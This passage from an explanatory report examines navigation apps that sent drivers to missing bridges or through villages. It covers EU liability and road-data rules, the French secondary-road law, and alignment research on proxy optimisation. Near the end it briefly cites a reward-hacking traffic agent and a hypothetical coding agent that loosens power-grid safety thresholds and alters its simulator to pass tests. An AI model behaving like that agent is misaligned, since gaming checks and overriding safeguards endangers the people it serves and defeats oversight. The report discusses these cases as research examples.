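Most of the evidence would be on the company's servers. Once the family had presented enough facts to make its claim plausible, it could ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court would limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate, and could keep trade secrets confidential. The most useful records would be the resident's report, the company's record of how it handled that report, and the log of the driver's last trip.

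The family might also want to know how many other drivers the app had sent towards the bridge and how many had turned back. Somebody might have to compile those figures first, and the recitals include newly compiled documents among the evidence that courts can order. But *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that national laws differ. Denmark's draft expressly allows such orders, whereas Finland's lets courts decide only how a company presents evidence it already has.

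#### What the court would presume

The court would presume that the app was defective if the company failed to disclose evidence as ordered, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use had caused the death. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle. A spoken instruction to drive onto a missing bridge looks similar, although the company would say that the software had worked normally.

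A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The family would then have to show only that a defect, or its link to the death, was likely. If a court normally wanted to be about 90% sure and the family's evidence made a defect 60% likely, the family would ordinarily lose. With the presumption, it would win unless the company rebutted it. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain in those countries.

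If the family established that the app was defective and the accident was typical of that defect, the court would presume that the defect caused the death. Driving off a missing bridge is a typical result of being routed over it. The family would still need evidence that the driver was using the app that night, which could come from the trip log or a phone still showing the route. No published record has established that the driver was using the app in the Hickory or Uttar Pradesh cases.

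#### The defences that remain

The company could argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Most of the countries in the survey by Freeman and colleagues keep this defence, but Finland does not. The defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not on what the company knew, so it would almost certainly fail when a resident had discovered the problem by looking at the river.

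The company would owe the victim just as much even though the road authority had failed to put up a barrier, because a third party's failure does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. National law might let the company recover some of the money from the authority. The company could not rely on its terms of use either, because no contract can limit this liability towards the victim.

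The driver's own fault is a more promising defence, since it can reduce or eliminate the award. A court would typically cut the award in proportion to the driver's share of the blame, whereas in North Carolina even a small share could leave the family with nothing. National law would determine whether the family could also claim for grief.

The company's best defence is probably that the map was information and so not a product. It would then argue that the driver wasn't following the app.

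### What road authorities must publish

Compensation comes only after the driver has been harmed. An app can route drivers around a closed bridge only if it has data on the closure, and the EU has two regulations on sharing such data. The older one, Delegated Regulation 886/2013 (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive 2010/40/EU*, 2013), aims to give drivers basic safety information free of charge "where possible".

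The regulation covers eight kinds of hazard:

- slippery roads
- people, animals or debris on the road
- unprotected accident sites
- short-term roadworks
- poor visibility
- drivers going the wrong way
- exceptional weather
- unmanaged blockages, meaning those that nobody has properly secured and signposted

A broken bridge without barriers would arguably be an unmanaged blockage. The regulation, which has applied in full since October 2015, requires road operators and information services to collect and share data on these hazards and warn drivers. But it covers only the trans-European road network, the EU's main long-distance routes, and not the country roads where bridges like the one in Uttar Pradesh stand.

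The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/670* (2022) extended the rules on real-time traffic information, which had applied to motorways, priority areas and the trans-European network, to regional and urban roads, according to Agence Europe's *Real-time traffic data, European Commission extends provision of data*. The compliance date was 1 January 2025, according to EFTA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/670*.

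Authorities share road data, such as closures, roadworks and traffic restrictions, through national access points. These are online portals where companies can find and reuse the data. Navigation services that use it also have duties, such as processing updates promptly and reporting errors to the authority that supplied the data.

The regulation leaves two gaps for small roads. It does not itself require authorities to start collecting data or to digitise paper records, although a 2023 amendment to the EU's directive on intelligent transport systems makes some kinds of data compulsory in stages. A closure recorded only on a sign and in a note at a council office may therefore never reach an app. The regulation also generally excludes private roads, so it would probably not have covered the bridge in Hickory.

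Better public data would also strengthen a family's claim. If the authority in the hypothetical case had published the closure in 2027, the family could argue that the public was entitled to expect the app to use that information, even if no resident had sent a report.

### The French rules on secondary roads

France regulates the routes that navigation services suggest. Article 122 of its climate law of 22 August 2021 amended the transport code to require these services to show restrictions in low-emission zones and rank suggested routes by environmental impact. They also must not encourage the mass use of secondary roads to relieve roads built for heavy traffic.

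A French decree of 3 August 2022 lets the authority that regulates traffic on a road classify it as secondary if it isn't meant for intensive through traffic. The decree's main rule, quoted in Potier's written question to the French government, *Circulation routière sur les territoires et assistants de navigation*, requires navigation services to "strive" to suggest routes that avoid mass use of these roads. Because this is a duty to try rather than a ban, a village would have to show more than heavy traffic outside its school to prove a breach.

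"Mass use" is also hard for an ordinary app to detect, because the app calculates each driver's route separately and a single car doesn't amount to mass use. If a village street can reasonably take 200 cars an hour and local people account for 150, an app would have to count the drivers it was sending there and stop after 50. If three companies each allowed 50, the street would get 300 cars an hour even though every company had kept to the limit. User-optimal routing alone can't meet such a rule, because each route would have to depend on how many other drivers were already on the street.

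The rule doesn't require services to avoid secondary roads during closures, accidents, roadworks or temporary traffic measures on the main road, or when weather affects its surface or visibility. Ordinary congestion isn't an exception, so a village beside a motorway should keep its protection during a normal rush hour or a holiday queue. It would lose that protection after a motorway crash. The exception is reasonable, since drivers need some way round, but it leaves residents exposed when most drivers want to leave the motorway.

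Since March 2023, route planners for lorries have also had to include lorry restrictions. This does not help lorry drivers who use an ordinary car app. The rule might also affect liability, because the Product Liability Directive presumes a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If a lorry planner ignored a bridge's weight limit and the bridge collapsed, an injured driver could rely on this presumption once France had transposed the directive. A court would first have to accept that a rule about routes is a product safety requirement.

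### Evidence that the French rules work

There is little published evidence on compliance, and most of it comes from complaints. In January 2023, Bazin told the government in *Procédure pour modifier les itinéraires des assistants de navigation (GPS)* that many mayors were complaining about lorries passing through their towns. He wrote that asking map companies for a correction was complicated and that they did not always make it. That May, nine months after the decree, Potier wrote that local officials still saw too much goods traffic on secondary roads and that apps were still choosing the shortest or fastest route. He asked how the government would enforce the rules.

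The government's reply in October 2023 described two data systems and mentioned no inspection, fine or court case. Secondary roads would go into BD TOPO, a national map database, and the mapping institute that runs it was planning a portal where local authorities could edit it. The second system, DiaLog, was still under development and would collect restrictions on lorries. It might later show authorities which restrictions the navigation services had included and let the authorities report omissions.

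These complaints do not prove that companies broke the law. An app can't give special treatment to a road that no authority has registered as secondary, and in 2023 the tools for registering such roads were unfinished. Researchers could test compliance fairly cheaply by choosing roads that are about to enter the database and requesting the same trips from each app before and after. Similar roads that stayed unregistered would serve as a comparison. If the apps sent trips along the newly registered roads as often as before, on days without a crash or closure on the main road, the rule would be having no effect.

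## What the cases show about specifying an objective

The EU's rules on closure data give navigation apps better information, while the French rules on secondary roads are meant to change what the apps optimise. Neither can replace the other, because an app that knew about every closure could still send traffic down a village street, and a rule about minor roads wouldn't have kept anyone off a missing bridge. The table sorts the main cases by what went wrong. Its third column assumes that the app still minimises the driver's travel time.

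| What went wrong | Clearest example | Would perfect data have prevented the harm? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective left out a danger | Baxter Street, Los Angeles | No | Put a price or limit on risk |
| The app drew a false inference from traffic data | Evacuated streets in Bel-Air | Only if the data included the evacuation | Find out why a road is empty |
| The map was out of date | Ramganga bridge | Yes | Report and check closures promptly |
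| A warning never reached the route calculation | Hickory bridge | Yes | Make somebody responsible for checking reports |
| The objective left out affected people | Villages near the Gotthard tunnel | No | Count residents, or let them restrict through traffic |

Some cases fit more than one row. In Hickory, the map had been out of date for seven years when a resident warned Google, and it stayed that way for two more. Better handling of reports might have saved Philip Paxson, but it would not have helped at the Ramganga, where no account mentions anyone telling Google about the gap.

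Each of the other remedies also addresses only a specific problem. A penalty based on past crashes would not have steered anyone away from either bridge. In Bel-Air, more probe data could have strengthened the false inference by confirming that traffic on the evacuated streets moved freely. Counting other drivers' delay, as Google partly did in its ten-city experiment, would not have prevented any of these harms.

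*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) classifies the failures of AI in general in a similar way. An AI system can fail people because its objective is wrong, because it and the people it serves have different information, or because it serves some people at the expense of others. Improving one of these doesn't guarantee that the others improve. Under this classification, Baxter Street is a problem of objectives, and the two bridges are problems of information. The Gotthard villages raise the question of whose interests count. LaCroix thinks institutions have to settle that question because engineers can't do it alone.

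### Whether these are just map errors

An engineer could reply that most of these failures have little to do with objectives. Drivers want the quickest route, the apps searched for it, and sometimes the data were wrong.

Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, provide some support for this reply. They collected 158 English-language news reports of serious incidents involving navigation systems and sorted them by cause. Where the reports gave enough detail, missing or wrong information about a road, such as its surface, width or headroom, contributed to 53% of incidents. Missing or incorrect map features, such as the roads themselves, contributed to only 4%. Journalists favour deadly and unusual events, so these percentages may not hold for navigation errors in general. Better data would also help only if the app used it, for example by checking whether a road's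 surface suits the type of car.

Perfect data would have prevented some of the harm. An app with such data would not have sent anyone to the bridges in Hickory or Uttar Pradesh, because no car could complete those routes. On the night of the Banas accident, it would have found every crossing closed. It would also have kept the Las Vegas traffic off the washed-out track, though it might still send drivers down a track that damaged their cars without slowing them down.

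The Bel-Air case is less clear. An app with perfect data on traffic speeds would still have favoured the evacuated streets, while a record of the roadblocks would have ruled them out. But if the police had not yet arrived and a driver could have got through ten minutes ahead of the flames, the evacuated street would in fact have been the quickest route. A closure stops a time-minimising app from choosing that street because an official has already judged the danger and put that judgement in a form the app can use.

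On Baxter Street and in the Gotthard villages, perfect data could have made things worse by revealing more shortcuts. The engineer is therefore right about the three broken or flooded crossings where people died, but wrong about open roads that are dangerous to drive or where the traffic burdens other people.

The objective also determines what an app does when its data are uncertain. Suppose a report implies a 50% chance that a bridge is missing. Taking the bridge route saves 10 minutes if the bridge is there and adds 8 minutes if the driver has to turn back. An app that minimises expected travel time will send the driver to the bridge, for an average saving of 1 minute. It treats a missing bridge as a delay, so the calculation leaves out the chance that the driver won't see the gap.

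A poor objective can also keep a known error on the map, as when a company ranks reports by traffic instead of danger.

### How optimisation seeks out errors

An app that picks the route with the lowest estimated time is more likely to pick one whose time it has underestimated. Suppose twenty routes all take 30 minutes, and the app's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The lowest of the twenty estimates will be about 26.3 minutes on average. With only five routes, it would be about 27.7 minutes, so comparing more routes lowers the winning estimate even though the trip still takes 30 minutes.

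When a map wrongly shows a good road as closed, drivers lose a little time on another road. That does less damage than wrongly showing a missing bridge as open, because the app may then recommend the bridge as a shortcut.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse when this kind of selection does harm. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat a measure as the sum of the true goal and an error, and ask what happens to the goal as someone selects for ever higher values of the measure. If both parts follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising too. For example, if the goal and the error are independent and the goal has four times the error's variance, about 80% of a very high score comes from the goal.

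The result can reverse if the error occasionally takes extreme values. In the paper's example, the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest, so selecting for the highest scores drives the goal towards its minimum. Ordinary mistakes about traffic speed resemble the first case, without extreme errors. A missing bridge is more like the second, because the app predicts a one-minute crossing where no car can cross. However, these results apply to scores that rise without limit, and an app choosing among a few real routes may never get close to that.

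One remedy is to optimise less hard. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, suggest designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. If a false shortcut ranks first among twenty routes, an app that picks at random from the top five will send a fifth of drivers there instead of all of them. However, many drivers will get a slightly slower route on ordinary days. Closing the road is much better when the hazard is known.

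### When an objective leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a machine whose objective omits some of what a person values. In their model, the person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The machine's objective rises with some of these attributes and does not depend on the rest. The machine raises that objective as far as it can, and nobody changes the objective along the way.

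They first prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase something its objective includes.

That need not leave the person worse off overall, because the counted attributes have improved. A second theorem gives conditions under which it does. Roughly, large enough changes to the world in any direction must be either impossible or very bad for the person, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The person's well-being then falls below any chosen level, including where it started. In the paper's example of a system that recommends online content, optimising advertising revenue and engagement quality raises total value at first, then lowers it as the system sacrifices diversity and community well-being.

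A routing app can optimise harder by searching more roads. Suppose a driver would accept an extra minute on each trip to avoid one crash per million trips, but the app counts only travel time.

| Roads the app searches | Quickest route | Crashes per million trips | Minutes plus risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main roads | 40 min | 4 | 44 |
| Main and secondary roads | 36 min | 6 | 42 |
| Every lane and track | 34 min | 20 | 54 |

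Each wider search finds a quicker route. The first saves four minutes and adds a small risk, so it leaves the driver better off. The second saves only two minutes and adds far more risk, so the driver would have been better off with an app that didn't search the lanes.

This translation has limits. Time and safety don't always compete, since freeways can be both faster and safer. The missing bridges don't fit the model at all, because directing a driver to one endangers the driver without saving time. An app also chooses from a limited set of roads, so it can't keep trading away safety for ever smaller time savings, as the machine in the model can.

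The model fits residential streets somewhat better, since using the road to save commuters time makes it less quiet for residents. Even there, quiet doesn't fall to its minimum, because traffic slows as cars fill the street and the app eventually stops sending more. But the app stops only when the route no longer saves commuters time, and residents may have been suffering long before then.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) disputes how much the theorem proves. In one example, total value is happiness plus beauty, but the objective counts only happiness. Optimisation ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 units of each, but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each. A driver who used to take a slow, dangerous road out of habit can likewise gain from an app that ignores danger.

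Neth also argues that the theorem's main condition is too strict in another way, because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though optimising a proxy can do harm in those cases too. The NeurIPS review summary for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) records a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. For navigation, the theorem is best read as a warning about a possible pattern. Finding out whether a given app has reached the harmful stage requires measurements of roads and crashes.

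Adding the missing attribute isn't always enough. Cross and colleagues study objectives that include everything people value but trade the parts off at the wrong rates. They prove that any outcome that can't improve in one respect without getting worse in another can result from some such objective. An app that counts crash risk but gives it too little weight may therefore still choose a very dangerous road to save time, though it would never choose a road that was both slower and more dangerous than another. The proof shows that such bad objectives exist, but not how likely a designer is to end up with one.

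Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The machine could leave unchanged everything its objective omits, which for an app might mean never adding traffic to a residential street. But somebody has to know what the objective omits. Alternatively, people could keep revising the objective as they see the effects. The proof that this works assumes that the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to respond between revisions, and that it wastes nothing it takes from the omitted attributes. Neither Bel-Air nor Hickory met the first condition. In Bel-Air, the fire moved faster than the closure reports, and in Hickory, Google had apparently not acted on a resident's warning after two years.

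### What drivers can and cannot correct

A driver who sees a barrier, a flooded dip or a dirt track can refuse to go on. But drivers can't see a road's crash rate, darkness can hide a gap like the one in Hickory, and a convoy like the one in the Mojave can make a bad track look safe.

Instructions can mislead even an attentive driver. Lin and colleagues describe a man who came to a freeway ramp directly beside a railway line at night. The device told him to turn right, and he turned onto the tracks. About ten kilometres later a train destroyed the car, though he jumped out in time. The map may have been accurate, but "turn right" didn't distinguish between the ramp and the tracks.

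Unfamiliar roads make mistakes harder to catch. Of the incidents in the collection where it was known whether the driver was local, 78% involved non-local drivers. This overstates the effect of unfamiliarity, because people probably use navigation more when they are away from home. If non-locals made 60% of all trips with navigation, their incident rate would be about 2.4 times that of locals, but if they made 78%, the rates would be equal.

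Drivers seem to rely more on their own judgement where they know the roads. *Driving with Guidance* (2023) describes research by Bonsall, who found that people were less likely to follow route guidance in familiar areas. Drivers who don't know an area are therefore more likely to need protection from a bad route, because they are less able to spot it and more likely to follow it.

Experiments show that people don't always choose the quickest route. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers* (2019) describes research in which drivers said speed was their main consideration, yet 49.1% chose the fuel-saving route home on a prototype navigation screen. It also notes that researchers who inferred compliance from GPS tracks often didn't know whether the drivers had been following directions at all.

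Choosing between two safe routes on a screen is a poor test of what people do in danger. A guide-robot experiment that Paul Robinette and colleagues published in 2016 is a closer test. They filled part of a building with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. People on foot in a staged emergency may behave differently from drivers, and some participants may have assumed that the researchers would keep them safe. Searches up to December 2026 found no controlled experiment that gave drivers dangerous directions, even in a simulator.

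A Swiss research team that studied such incidents favours giving drivers more responsibility. SNSF's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* describes cars and delivery vans that keep getting stuck on a steep gravel path in Herisau that is closed to vehicles. Drivers could avoid this by paying more attention to signs. The article also describes Easter traffic near San Bernardino, where navigation systems send so many drivers off the motorway into villages that residents can't get through. Paying more attention to the road wouldn't solve this, because each driver may be obeying every sign.

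Asking people to check the app more often would also be risky. Lin and colleagues linked distraction by the device to 21 deadly incidents, and in five of them people were using features they didn't need for navigating. They write that general warnings to watch the road are known to have little effect. They suggest giving locals and visitors different displays, and leaving a road out of the network until the map records basic facts such as its surface and headroom. Leaving out such roads would protect drivers who can't judge them for themselves, but it could also cut off the people who live on them.

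### How far the comparison with other AI systems holds

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) uses driving to explain the gap between what people want from an AI system and what its developers train it to do. People want a self-driving car to drive safely and comfortably, and a natural proxy is to imitate human drivers. A car that gets better at the proxy can then get worse at the real goal. This doesn't require deception or bad intent, since optimising an incomplete criterion can be enough. The navigation cases fit that description well.

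The paper also argues that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in a proxy. In a 2022 example, Pan and colleagues trained software to control some of the cars in a simulation of a ramp joining a highway, and rewarded it for high average speed instead of short journeys. More capable versions learned to hold cars back on the ramp so that highway traffic moved quickly. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites their classification of faulty proxies, which includes those that give the right goals the wrong weights and those that measure the wrong thing, as average speed does here.

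*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes catastrophes that result from extraordinary competence. In one example, a coding agent manages software for a power grid, and its objective depends on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent couldn't do so much damage. Most failures of navigation apps have a different cause. The app in Hickory lacked a basic fact about the road, and a more capable system might have noticed the lack of traffic or read the resident's report.

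A navigation app can't remove a barrier, rewrite a closure report or drive the car, and a driver or police officer can stop the trip. These safeguards are weaker when the same company's software also drives the car. In Marklund and colleagues' model, limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can make it both safe and useful. Limiting an app's ability to find closed roads would only make it worse, but limiting how many back streets it searches might help.

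Route calculations are also easier to inspect. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained AI system doesn't fully satisfy even its training objective, which is at best a proxy for its developers' real goal. Dijkstra's algorithm, by contrast, finds the route with the lowest total weight, given the weight assigned to each road segment. An engineer who wants to know why an app chose a desert track can compare the track's weights with the highway's. This becomes harder as companies train models to estimate travel times and drivers' preferences, but the engineer can still read the number each model assigns to a road.

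The two kinds of system also differ in how well individual repairs work. Google's repair in the Mojave covered only the tracks involved. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that designers can usually correct a particular failure once they find it, but argue that a very capable agent in a complex world has too many ways to fail for anyone to list in advance. Their theorem assumes that the objective is fixed and, in its basic form, that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Roads, however, have much in common, so a company that learns of one impassable track can look for others with the same surface and the same lack of ordinary cars, and the number of roads to check is limited.
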